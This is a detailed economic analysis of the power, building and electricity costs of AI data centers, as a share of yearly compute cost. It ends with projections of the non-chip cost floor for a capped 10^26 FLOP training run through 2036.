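Developers who can't get a grid connection soon enough mostly turn to natural gas. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives prices for four kinds of equipment that make electricity from gas. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive generators. Industrial turbines are simpler machines designed to stay in one place. Gas engines work like car engines on a much larger scale. Fuel cells use a chemical reaction instead of burning the gas.

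| Equipment | Outlay per kW | Capital cost per kWh | Fuel cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbines | $1,700–2,000 | 2.5–2.9¢ | 3.6–5.0¢ |
| Industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 2.2–2.6¢ | 3.6–5.0¢ |
| Gas engines | $1,700–2,000 | 2.5–2.9¢ | less than turbines at part load |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | 4.4–5.8¢ | 2.4–2.8¢ |

The outlays are from SemiAnalysis, and the costs per kWh are calculated from them. The calculations use a 20-year life, an 8% cost of capital, an 80% load factor and gas at $4 per million British thermal units (BTU). Fuel cells need 6,000–7,000 BTU to produce a kWh. Pandey and colleagues rate them as equal in efficiency to the best large power stations, which are 50–80% more efficient than a turbine running alone, so such a turbine needs roughly 9,000–12,600 BTU per kWh.

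On these figures, turbines are slightly cheaper than fuel cells, but fuel cells would be cheaper if gas were expensive. At $10 per million BTU, fuel costs 9–13 cents per kWh for a turbine and 6–7 cents for a fuel cell, a saving that more than covers the fuel cell's higher upfront cost. However, the working parts of a fuel cell last only five or six years.

Capital and fuel together cost 6–9 cents per kWh, well below Rabobank's range of 10–16.5 cents for power generated at data centers. Maintenance, spare machines and the supplier's profit probably explain most of the difference. If a developer spreads the outlay over five years instead of 20 and can't resell the equipment, the capital cost per kWh is two and a half times as high.

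Spare machines are a particular burden for small sites. Pandey and colleagues describe a data center that needs 200 MW. To cover one breakdown and one machine out for maintenance, it might install nine 30 MW turbines (270 MW) or 26 engines of 11 MW (286 MW). A site with 50 MW of IT power could need about 70 MW on the hottest days. Under the same rule, it would need at least nine 11 MW engines (99 MW), costing $168–198 million, or five 30 MW turbines (150 MW), costing $255–300 million, so a small developer is better off with engines.

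Solar panels with batteries avoid the fuel bill but need far more equipment. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, a site drawing 48 MW around the clock needs at least 190 MW of panels. It also needs about 770 MWh of storage for 16 hours without useful sun, and more for cloudy weeks. According to Pandey and colleagues, large batteries typically run for two to four hours, so the site would need at least four times the usual storage for its load.

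Vabson and colleagues built a model that searches American counties for the cheapest way to supply a 200 MW data center. The options were solar, wind, geothermal, small nuclear reactors, batteries and the grid, and the model's solutions relied mainly on a combination of solar and the grid. The researchers assumed a cost of capital of only 1.2%. At 8%, the annualized cost of panels and batteries would be about 80% higher, so the result is weak evidence of what a commercial developer would find cheapest.

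### How much backup to buy

Operators traditionally design data centers to run 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. They need backup generators and batteries because the grid alone isn't that reliable. According to Pandey and colleagues, the average American customer has power 99.93% of the time, which means about six hours without it each year.

Training can tolerate those six hours because developers regularly save the model's state and restart from the last copy, as they already do after other interruptions. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, reports that many of the AI data centers Meta builds for itself aim for only 99% availability and have no backup generators.

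Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put backup generators at about $1 million per MW; Bernstein's higher figure includes turbines. For a site with 50 MW of IT power, that is $50 million, or about $5.1 million a year over 20 years at 8%. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud company earns $10–12 million a year from each MW, or around $63,000 an hour for the whole site. At that rate, losing six hours would cost less than $400,000. Even if every outage wasted several more hours of work, the generators wouldn't pay for themselves.

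But a late entrant in a country with frequent power cuts should probably keep its generators. At the same value per hour, they break even at about 80 hours of outages a year, or 99.1% grid availability.

Some operators that generate power on site only until their grid connection is ready have little redundancy. At sites in Memphis and in Abilene, Texas, xAI and the developer Crusoe ran training clusters without diesel generators and could avoid buying many spare turbines. The turbines can serve as backup once the site is connected. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, operators that expect the connection within about two years tend to buy backup generators at the start, while those that will stay off the grid much longer tend to postpone or skip them.

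### What the utility asks for in advance

Connecting a data center is a gamble for a utility, which may build lines and power stations for a customer that never arrives. Utilities increasingly pass this risk to the developer, in ways that a construction budget can easily miss:

- **Deposits.** The developer hands over cash as security before the utility starts work. Even if the utility returns it later, the developer loses the use of the money in the meantime.
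- **Letters of credit.** A bank promises to pay the utility if the developer fails to. The bank charges a yearly fee and may reduce what else the developer can borrow.
- **Take-or-pay contracts.** The developer pays for a minimum amount of power each year whether or not it uses it.
- **Network upgrades.** The developer pays for new lines and transformers elsewhere on the grid, beyond its own substation.

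Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Switch, a data center company, arranged a multi-billion-dollar letter-of-credit facility in 2026 to back such obligations. The utility often pays no penalty if it delivers the power late. The technology news site The Information reported that in January 2026 the US Department of Energy and several mid-Atlantic governors effectively demanded that data center builders sign 15-year contracts for electricity from new power stations.

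Take-or-pay terms would be hardest on a late entrant that wants only one training run. Under a hypothetical 15-year contract for 60 MW, the entrant must pay for at least 60% of that capacity whether or not it uses it. At 8.34 cents per kWh, the minimum bill is $26 million a year and $395 million over the contract, whereas the electricity for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $8 million. The entrant could recover much of the difference by running models for customers or by passing the contract to someone else, but a lender would still want proof that it could pay the full amount, and a government can offer such a guarantee more easily than a start-up can.

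### Why prices rose in 2025 and 2026

Turner & Townsend's index rose 5.5% in 2025, after 9.0% the year before. In 2026 the worldwide average rose 6%, but Al Bayan reports 13% for North America and Europe. Cushman & Wakefield's guide similarly shows American and Canadian costs per MW rising 21% since late 2024, or roughly 11% a year. Price changes varied more across Asia-Pacific. Ready Media's *Power Play* (2026) reports increases of 22.7% in Singapore, 20.9% in Japan and 3.8% in Australia, and none in New Zealand, while Shanghai's price in the Turner & Townsend index fell.

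Construction costs have risen more steadily over a longer period. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* puts the worldwide average at $7.7 million per MW in 2020 and $10.7 million in 2025, a rise of 7% a year, and forecasts $11.3 million for 2026.

Higher prices for equipment and materials explain part of the recent jump. CRE Daily reports that switchgear prices rose 60% between December 2021 and early 2026, while prices rose 33% for generators and motors, 32% for cooling equipment and 29% for transformers. Copper, which goes into nearly all of them, rose 45% in 2025, according to The Information. Gas turbine makers have full order books and are raising prices.

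The evidence on labor is mixed. Orion's *U.S. Construction Cost Pressures Shift From Labor to Materials* cites an index of American building costs that rose 4.7% in the year to August, while its skilled-labor component rose only 1.5%. But that index covers all kinds of building. In Turner & Townsend's latest survey, 81% of data center specialists reported moderate or severe shortages of skilled workers, especially for electrical and mechanical work. UA.News says rushed schedules also make contractors pay for overtime and charge more for the risk of finishing late.

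Paul Barry, who leads Turner & Townsend's data center business in North America, expects increases of 6–10% over the next year. Some of this inflation comes from the AI boom, so an agreement that reduced demand for new data centers could ease it. A developer with no deadline could also avoid some of the overtime.

### A priced list for a 50 MW site

The list below is for a liquid-cooled site in Texas with 50 MW of IT power. It starts from the 2026–27 price for Dallas, $10.51 per watt, and adds 8.5% for liquid cooling to get $11.40. The electricity line assumes the servers average 80% of rated power and PUE averages 1.2, so the site draws 48 MW on average.

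| Item | Basis | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment and installation | 48% of $11.40 per watt | 274 |
| Cooling and other mechanical work | 33% | 188 |
| Structure and interior | 9% | 51 |
| Contractor's site costs and fees | 10% | 57 |
| Land | $0.6–1.6 million per MW | 31–82 |
| Substation and line | assumed | 10–40 |
| Design fees and owner's contingency | assumed, 10% of construction | 57 |
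| Fiber, 20 km | $40,000–75,000 per km | 1–2 |
| **Total outlay** | | **about 670–750** |
| Electricity, 420 GWh a year | 8.34–9.5¢ per kWh | 35–40 a year |
| Maintenance | KPMG's $1.5–2 million for 30 MW, scaled up | 2.5–3.3 a year |
| *Saving without backup generators* | $1 million per MW | −50 |
| *Extra outlay for gas engines with spares* | 99 MW at $1,700–2,000 per kW | +168–198 |

The total comes to $13.4–15 million per MW, close to Bernstein's figure and to the $14–16 million average in CBRE's *Midyear Outlook*. A developer that buys gas engines would pay for fuel and maintenance instead of electricity. For a developer that instead pays an outside supplier Rabobank's 10–16.5 cents per kWh, that price already covers the engines, so adding their cost separately would count it twice.

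Spreading the outlay over 20 years at 8% and adding the yearly bills gives a non-chip cost of about $250–285 for each MWh the site uses. McKinsey's estimates for its five countries range from $200 to nearly $380.

A run at 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 0.5 MW on H100s, so no one would build a site like this for it. According to McKinsey, space in an existing data center rents for $200–380 per kW per month for smaller customers, so three months would cost $300,000 to $570,000. If the rent doesn't include electricity, that would add about $80,000 at the average American price.

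## Working out the share of cost that is not chips

Published figures for electricity's share of the cost of AI range from 2% to nearly 10%. They differ mostly because analysts calculate different ratios. Some divide the power bill by a year's costs, a company's revenue, or everything a developer spends on a model, including salaries. Others leave out the power bill and give the building's share of a construction budget.

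For a cost floor, the useful version is

non-chip share = yearly non-chip cost / (yearly non-chip cost + yearly chip-side cost)

The share of cost that is not chips gives the cost floor as a fraction of today's cost. Both parts of the calculation have to be yearly amounts, so purchase prices have to be converted first.

### From a purchase price to a yearly cost

The multiplier in the annualized-cost formula given earlier is called the capital recovery factor. Banks use the same calculation to set fixed mortgage payments.

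Suppose a developer spends $100 on chips that last five years, using capital that costs 9% a year. The factor is 0.257, so the chips cost $25.71 a year. In the first year, $9.00 of that covers the cost of capital and $16.71 repays part of the $100. In the second year only $83.29 is outstanding, so the cost of capital falls to $7.50 and repayment rises to $18.21. The fifth payment clears the balance.

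Company accounts usually report depreciation instead, which spreads the purchase price over the asset's life and ignores the cost of capital. For the chips, that gives $20 a year rather than $25.71. The gap is proportionally larger for a building. At 9%, $100 of building that lasts 14 years costs $12.84 a year, but depreciation is only $7.14. Estimates based on depreciation therefore understate the building's cost relative to that of the chips.

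### Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data center

The most detailed public estimate of yearly costs is a model that Epoch AI published in 2026. It describes a typical site that a large American cloud company owns and runs, with 1 GW of IT power from the grid. The site is filled with Nvidia's 72-chip racks of B200s. The estimated total is $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per MW. An earlier version by Amelia Michael, for a 100 MW site full of H100 servers, came to $10.8 million per MW.

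The electricity bill is easy to check. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.14, a load factor of 71% and a price of 8.34 cents per kWh:

1,000 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 per MWh = $591 million

The site draws 809 MW on average and uses about 7.1 million MWh a year. Electricity is therefore 7% of the yearly total.

For the building, the calculation needs the outlays. Epoch AI uses $38 billion per GW of IT power in its data center database, made up of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. The recovery factors are 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for facilities. Adding the $0.9 billion a year that Epoch AI gives for operating costs produces this:

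| Item | Outlay ($ billion) | Recovery factor | Yearly cost ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | 26 | 0.24 | 6.24 | 72% |
| Facility, land and utility works | 12 | 0.13 | 1.56 | 18% |
| Electricity | – | – | 0.59 | 7% |
| Maintenance, site staff, taxes, water | – | – | 0.31 | 4% |
| **Total** | **38** | | **8.70** | |

The rebuilt total is 2% above the published one. The difference could come from rounding or from the treatment of land. Land doesn't wear out, so Epoch AI counts only the return the owner could have earned by investing the money spent on it elsewhere, while the table applies the same factor to land as to the building.

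Everything except servers and networking costs $2.46 billion a year, or 28% of the total. The share is 26% without the last row, which includes staff and taxes. Ostrovsky is right that energy is cheap next to hardware, but energy is only part of the non-chip cost. Electricity makes up less than a quarter of it, and the building and its connections make up nearly two-thirds.

The facility's share is 32% of the outlay but only 18% of the yearly cost, because the building outlasts several generations of servers.

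The non-chip cost is about $305–345 for each MWh the site uses, compared with $250–285 for the 50 MW Texas site priced earlier. Most of the difference comes from the recovery factor. The Texas figure spread the outlay over 20 years at 8%, which gives a factor of 0.102. With Epoch AI's factor of 0.13, the Texas site costs about $295–335 per MWh.

### What moves the share

The cost of capital inferred from Epoch AI's factors is about 9%, and the inferred lifetimes are about five and a half years for servers and 14 years for buildings. Of these, server life matters most. Epoch AI reports that the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if servers last three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven. The building and electricity cost the same in both cases, so the non-chip share rises from 19% with three-year servers to 35% with seven-year ones, and electricity's share rises from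 4.5% to 8.4%.

The rising share here doesn't mean a higher floor, because the $2.46 billion stayed the same. The share depends on how long an analyst expects the chips to last, so comparing two percentages requires checking that assumption first.

Frontier companies replace chips early because their rivals have better ones. A late entrant aiming at a fixed ceiling has less reason to do so. If it kept the same servers for ten years, the total yearly cost would fall to about $6.5 billion and the non-chip share would rise to 38%, assuming the chips lasted that long and nobody wanted the space for more efficient hardware.

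The cost of capital changes the total yearly cost a lot but barely changes the non-chip share. A government that borrows at 4% would pay about $7.4 billion a year for the same site, with a non-chip share of 28%. A start-up whose investors want 15% would pay about $10.3 billion, with a non-chip share of 29%. A higher cost of capital raises the yearly cost of a long-lived building by a larger percentage than that of short-lived chips, but it doesn't raise the electricity bill, so the non-chip share stays nearly the same.

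Location matters more. At the 21 cents per kWh estimated earlier for London, electricity for the site would cost $1.5 billion a year, raising the non-chip share to 35%. Cheaper construction would lower the share. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the cost of building a 400 MW data center at about $4 billion in the United States and $2.4 billion in China. That saving of $4 million per MW, or about $0.5 million per MW a year when annualized, would cut the non-chip share of Epoch AI's site to 24%.

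Less efficient chips would reduce that saving. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system costs about $8 million and delivers nearly twice the computing speed of Nvidia's 72-chip rack, but uses much more power.

Several of Epoch AI's other assumptions fit an American cloud company better than a newcomer. The model leaves out sales tax, because most states exempt data center equipment, and allows for reductions in property tax. It also leaves out on-site generation. In a country that taxed imported servers, the chip-side cost would be higher and the non-chip share lower. The non-chip share would probably be higher for a developer that had to generate its own power.

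### Why other estimates look so different

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known low figure, putting energy at 2–6% of the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Research staff, including their shares in the company, made up 29–49% of that cost, and hardware made up 47–64%. The energy figure is now historical, but people still quote it, often without saying what it is a percentage of.

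In the same study, energy averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy for the final training run, across frontier models released since 2015. In Epoch AI's 2026 model, energy's share on the same basis is just under 9% ($0.59 billion of $6.83 billion). Cottier and colleagues say they left out the cost of the data center building, so neither the 2–6% nor the 9% includes it.

They also charged each run for the value its chips lost during training, rather than using a recovery factor. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its remaining value each year as better chips arrive, so the hardware cost is higher for a run on new chips than for one on three-year-old chips. They didn't include the cost of financing the purchase. The method suits a late entrant that buys second-hand hardware, but it requires guessing future chip prices.

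Investment banks tend to publish shares of capital spending instead. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, cites a Bank of America estimate that IT equipment accounts for about 80% of capital spending on current data centers. The bank expects that share to be 84% with Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips after the B200. Carnegie's own model uses Epoch AI's split, which puts IT at about 70%.

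Other banks put the IT share lower. Bernstein's prices per rack, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, give 58%. Goldman Sachs assumes that each Rubin chip, with its share of the server, costs $80,500 and draws 3,000 watts, and that the data center costs $15 million per MW. Chips and servers then cost about $27 million per MW, or 64% of the total. This calculation leaves out the $2,500 per kW that Goldman Sachs allows for new power supply, because the price of electricity should already cover power stations.

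Some of the spread may come from how networking is classified. Epoch AI counts the switches and cables between racks as IT, and counting them as part of the building instead gives a lower IT share.

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles many of Nvidia's servers, gives the highest estimate of the power bill. Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, that Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said a one-gigawatt Rubin site would cost up to $47 billion. It would hold 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, for a total of $32.4 billion, or 69% of the cost. Liu put electricity at $1.3 billion a year and hardware depreciation at six times that.

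A site drawing a full gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million MWh, so $1.3 billion implies about 15 cents per kWh. If the site ran at Epoch AI's load factor and PUE, the implied price would be 18 cents. Fifteen cents is nearly twice the average American industrial price but within Rabobank's range for power generated on site. Mujtaba gives neither the price nor the load behind Liu's figure, so it isn't clear whether Liu assumed expensive power or just multiplied by full capacity. The depreciation figure of $7.8 billion a year would write off the racks in a little over four years.

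Revenue is the least helpful denominator for a cost floor, because a fall in rental prices raises electricity's share of revenue even if the power bill stays the same. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that electricity generally takes less than 10% of an American AI data center's revenue, and less than 5% in their main case. They expect a 100 MW site to earn nearly $200 million a month once it is full, or about $24 million per MW a year. Epoch AI's figure for the electricity bill, $0.59 million per MW a year, would be 2.5% of that. It would be 5–6% of the $10–12 million per MW that SemiAnalysis estimated for AI cloud companies.

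Costs per gigawatt are comparable only if they use the same measure of power. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) gave a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, while the current figure is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. IT power is 1.14 times server power at the same site, so the older figure converts to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Most of the apparent 14% fall therefore comes from the change of measure. Per gigawatt of total facility power, Epoch AI gave about $30 billion in both years.

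The table below converts these estimates to shares of yearly cost. It applies Epoch AI's recovery factors to each split of the outlay and adds Epoch AI's operating costs, except that Foxconn's row uses Liu's power bill and Carnegie's row uses Carnegie's electricity price of 7.5 cents per kWh. For Bank of America, we applied the percentages to an outlay of $38 billion.

| Estimate | As published, or calculated from published prices | Electricity, share of yearly cost | All non-chip items, share of yearly cost |
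|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | IT is 68% of outlay | 7% | 28% |
| Bank of America | IT is about 80% of outlay | 6% | 21% |
| Goldman Sachs | IT is about 64% of outlay | 6% | 31% |
| Bernstein | IT is 58% of outlay | 8% | 37% |
| Foxconn | Racks are 69% of outlay; power costs $1.3 billion a year | 12% | 31% |
| Carnegie | Electricity is below 10% of revenue | 6% | 28% |
| Cottier and colleagues | Energy is 2–6% of development cost, or 9% of hardware plus energy | about 7% | buildings not counted |

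The 7% figure for Cottier and colleagues is based on the assumption that buildings and other operating costs add as much to the total as they do in Epoch AI's model.

When all the estimates use the same denominator, electricity is 6–8% of yearly cost in each except Foxconn's. The non-chip share varies more, from 21% to 37%, because analysts disagree about how spending divides between IT and everything else. Carnegie's row uses Epoch AI's hardware costs, so it isn't independent evidence. For an American site with new chips, a non-chip share of a quarter to a third seems fair.

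### Errors that distort the share

The most common mistake is to compare a yearly cost with an upfront outlay. Foxconn's yearly power bill is about 12% of the site's yearly cost but less than 3% of its $47 billion outlay, so comparing the bill with the outlay makes electricity look trivial.

News reports make this harder because they quote several kinds of price for the same capacity. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) gives the example of a site that costs $27 billion without the computing hardware and could represent 2 GW, or $13.5 billion per GW. An AI company might sign a five-year, $60 billion contract for 1 GW of finished capacity. Dividing the site cost per GW by the contract value would give a "building share" of 22%, but the contract also covers five years of electricity and the cloud company's profit, and the building will outlast the contract.

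Another mistake is to charge a whole building to one 90-day run. The 50 MW site in Texas cost $670–750 million. At an annual recovery factor of 0.13, using it for 90 days costs $21–24 million, about a thirtieth as much. The gap is similar for hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the equipment used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the final run used up only about $40 million in hardware value and electricity.

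The larger number matters to a late entrant, which has to raise the full outlay before it can train anything. Cottier and colleagues recommend purchase cost for judging barriers to entry and amortized cost for judging the economics of training. The smaller figure holds only if someone uses the site for the rest of its life. If the Texas building stood empty for the other nine months of the year, the run's share would be a full year's building cost, or $87–98 million. If a treaty inspector closed the site after one run and nobody else wanted it, it would be correct to charge the whole building to that run.

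A third kind of error is adding an electricity bill to rental prices, which already include electricity. The summary of the same study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), makes this clear.

Adding electricity to DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost would count it twice and inflate the total by 6%. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* quotes the company's calculation of $5.576 million, which assumes $2 per hour for each H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That is about 2.8 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kW per chip, they would use 3.9 GWh, worth about $330,000 at Epoch AI's electricity price. Adding this amount would also make electricity look like the only non-chip cost, when the $2 has to pay for the building too.

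### The non-chip bill for a run at 10²⁶ FLOP

An owner that trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s needs about 50 MW of IT power for 90 days and uses 98 GWh. With B200s, the owner uses 62 GWh and can shrink the site proportionally, to about 32 MW. The estimates below use the Texas prices, Epoch AI's recovery factor for buildings and 90 days' worth of each yearly cost. They leave out staff and taxes.

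| Cost of the run to an owner ($ million) | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Building, land and grid connection | 21–24 | 14–15 |
| Electricity | 8–9 | 5–6 |
| Maintenance | about 0.7 | about 0.5 |
| **Total non-chip cost** | **30–34** | **19–22** |

With the building spread over 20 years at 8%, the H100 total falls to $26–29 million.

At Epoch AI's hardware prices, the servers and networking for the B200 run cost about $49 million over the same 90 days. That brings the whole run to around $70 million, of which 28–31% is not chips. Michael's earlier model implies a total of about $133 million for 90 days on 50 MW of new H100s, with a non-chip share of 23–26%. An entrant that bought used H100s at a discount would pay less in total, but the same $30–34 million for power and buildings.

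These figures cover only the final run and assume that the owner will use the site for other work afterwards. If a newcomer's experiments needed as much computation relative to the final run as Olmo 3's did, the non-chip costs of the whole 17-month H100 project would be roughly $170–190 million.

The H100 run takes 70 million chip-hours, so renting the chips at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour costs $140 million, including power and the building. Prices per MW give similar totals. At SemiAnalysis's $10–12 million per MW a year, 50 MW for 90 days costs $123–148 million, and at the rate in the $60 billion contract it costs $148 million. Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?*, a less reliable source, attributes a wider range of $10–15 million to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, which would raise the upper end to $185 million.

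If the cloud company's costs resemble the owner's, power and buildings account for about $30–34 million of the $140 million, or a little under a quarter. The rest pays for the hardware and the cloud company's other costs and profit. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices were on average about twice the cost of owned hardware and energy, but they left buildings out of the cost of owning, so the true premium was smaller.

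An entrant could also buy chips and rent only the space. At McKinsey's $200–380 per kW a month, 50 MW for three months would cost $30–57 million, plus about $8 million for electricity if the rent excludes it. A customer this large would probably pay less, since McKinsey's range is for smaller customers. At most points in that range, renting would cost more than the owner's bill, but the entrant would not need $670–750 million for a building.

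## Projecting the floor as chips get cheaper and more efficient

Electricity tariffs and construction prices don't fall when Nvidia releases a better chip. That is the usual reason for expecting power and buildings to hold up the cost of a capped training run, and it is correct about the price of a megawatt. But a compute ceiling counts FLOP, and a better chip gets more FLOP out of each megawatt. The cost per FLOP depends on both:

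cost per FLOP = (S + F + E) / (η × u × 31.5 million)

The top line is the total yearly cost of one watt of IT power, and the bottom line is the number of useful FLOP that watt delivers per year.

- S is the annualized cost of servers and networking. At Epoch AI's prices this is $26 per watt times a recovery factor of 0.24, or $6.24.
- F is the annualized cost of the building, land and grid connection: $12 times 0.13, or $1.56.
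- E is the yearly electricity bill. A watt drawn all year comes to 8.76 kWh, so E is PUE × load factor × 8.76 × the price per kWh. With a PUE of 1.14, a load factor of 71% and a price of 8.34 cents, it is $0.59.
- η is energy efficiency, here the chips' peak FLOP per joule of rated IT power. For the B200 site priced earlier it is about 10¹². The chip alone does better than twice that, but the rest of the server and the network need power too.
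- u is compute utilization, taken as 40%.
- The 31.5 million is the number of seconds in a year.

PUE and load factor appear only in E because the owner pays for chips and buildings whether or not they draw power. (A hot site that needs a bigger cooling plant also has a higher F.) Utilization affects all costs per FLOP equally. A newcomer who reaches 25% instead of 40% pays 60% more per FLOP for hardware, building and electricity, so the floor is higher but its share of the total is the same. EPRI finds no clear trend in utilization over time, and since it can't exceed 100%, improvements from 40% could cut costs by at most about 2.5-fold.

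For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on B200s, the formula gives $49.5 million for hardware, $12.4 million for the building and $4.7 million for electricity, or $66.5 million in total. The building and electricity together account for $17 million, or 26%. The total is slightly below the earlier estimate of $70 million, which used Texas building prices, and it excludes maintenance, staff and taxes.

### Cheaper chips that are no more efficient

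If the hardware became free and η stayed the same, the run would still cost $17 million, so an entrant's cost would fall by at most a factor of 3.9. In general, the largest possible reduction factor is one divided by the non-chip share. That is 4 for a share of 25%, 4.8 for the lowest share calculated earlier (21%) and 2.7 for the highest (37%).

Each successive halving of the hardware price reduces the cost of the run by a smaller percentage. The first halving cuts it by 37%, and the fourth cuts the remaining cost by only 13%.

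Chip prices could fall a long way without better engineering. Nvidia's chips carry a high profit margin, as Epoch AI notes, and competition or a glut could shrink it. A government could also subsidize purchases, or companies could sell off old stock. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) observed that the cost of powering specialized chips was already becoming comparable to the cost of making them, before the maker's markup. They priced an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000, or 10% of the chip's price. The electricity figure covers only the chip's own 700 watts. At the 1.4 kW per chip used earlier, which includes the rest of the site, the electricity would cost about $6,000.

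Ho and colleagues conclude that expensive power limits how cheap computing can get, however little the hardware costs. But their limit applies to chips that can't get any more efficient, and current chips are far from that point.

### How fast price and efficiency are improving

When η rises, the floor at a fixed ceiling falls. Hardware cost per FLOP falls as fast as price-performance improves. Non-chip cost per FLOP falls as fast as energy efficiency improves, less any increase in the price of buildings and power. The non-chip share grows if hardware cost per FLOP falls faster than non-chip cost per FLOP.

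According to Epoch AI's latest figure, updated on 5 November 2026, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. The gains come in spurts as buyers move to a new generation of chips. Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, with its P100, from 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times more cost-effective. Over nine years, that also works out at 49% a year.

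Other estimates of price-performance growth are lower. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimates that price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, which is growth of 39% a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a historical rate of about 30% a year.

The best source on the efficiency of whole systems is a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that entered service between 2019 and early 2025. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year and their power needs 2.0-fold. These figures imply an efficiency gain of 1.25-fold a year, but the researchers measured 1.34-fold directly, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. Most of the gap looks like rounding, because they also describe power needs as doubling every 13 months, which is closer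 to 1.9-fold a year and implies an efficiency gain of 1.32-fold.

| Estimate | Price-performance, yearly gain | Energy efficiency, yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 study | 39% | 26% |
| Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) | – | 40% |
| Pilz and colleagues, whole systems | about 32%, from performance and hardware cost | 34% |
| EPRI, past trend | – | 26–40% |
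| EPRI, projection | – | 33–52% |
| Epoch AI, purchases since 2023 | 49% | – |

The upper end of EPRI's projection assumes that developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training. The 26% and 40% figures differ mainly because the first comes from 47 chips of all kinds and the second from nine of the most widely used. Recent products are consistent with either figure. EPRI calculates that the B200 improved on the H100 by 27% a year, while Google's TPU v6 was 67% more efficient than a chip released just over a year earlier.

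Nearly all of this improvement comes from the chips. Pilz and colleagues attribute less than 5% a year to better cooling and power conversion, and little room remains for further gains there. At a PUE of 1.14, perfect cooling would save only 12% of a site's energy. Where an owner hadn't disclosed a system's power, however, they estimated it by assuming that chips always take the same fraction of IT power, so those estimates wouldn't show it if networks or memory had improved more slowly than chips.

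OpenAI's data center capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million. That implies efficiency improved by 34% a year, the same rate Pilz and colleagues found. But Epoch AI derived the computing power from the capacity and chip specifications, so the match reflects how quickly OpenAI adopted new chips more than efficiency in use.

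The headline rates (49% for price-performance, 34% for efficiency) suggest that the non-chip share is growing. If price-performance is improving faster than efficiency, the price of hardware per watt should be falling. Pilz and colleagues estimate that xAI's Colossus, built with H100s and the similar H200s, had $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 MW, or $23 per watt of site power. Epoch AI's B200 site also comes to $23 once its $26 per watt of IT power is converted to site power. For Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, the Goldman Sachs and Foxconn figures given earlier work out at $27 and $32 per watt. These figures show no steady fall, so the two trends may be closer than the headline rates suggest. The comparison is rough, because Pilz and colleagues expect their hardware costs to be within a factor of three of the true values only 90% of the time.

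### A 10²⁶ run in 2031 and 2036

The projections start from the $66.5 million run and use constant dollars. In every case, hardware price-performance improves by 40% a year, a middling figure, which cuts the hardware cost from $49.5 million to $9.2 million after five years and $1.7 million after ten. Efficiency improves by 26%, 40% or 52% a year in three of the cases. A fourth assumes no efficiency improvement, as the strongest version of the floor argument requires.

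In the "rising" rows, buildings and electricity get 4% more expensive each year on top of general inflation. JLL's construction figures imply roughly that rate for buildings if inflation averages 3%. Applying it to electricity is an assumption.

| Efficiency gain a year | Non-chip prices | Floor in 2031 ($ million) | Total in 2031 ($ million) | Share | Floor in 2036 ($ million) | Total in 2036 ($ million) | Share |
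|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flat | 17.1 | 26.3 | 65% | 17.1 | 18.8 | 91% |
| None | Rising | 20.8 | 30.0 | 69% | 25.3 | 27.0 | 94% |
| 26% | Flat | 5.4 | 14.6 | 37% | 1.7 | 3.4 | 50% |
| 26% | Rising | 6.5 | 15.7 | 42% | 2.5 | 4.2 | 59% |
| 40% | Flat | 3.2 | 12.4 | 26% | 0.6 | 2.3 | 26% |
| 40% | Rising | 3.9 | 13.1 | 30% | 0.9 | 2.6 | 34% |
| 52% | Flat | 2.1 | 11.3 | 19% | 0.3 | 2.0 | 13% |
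| 52% | Rising | 2.6 | 11.8 | 22% | 0.4 | 2.1 | 18% |

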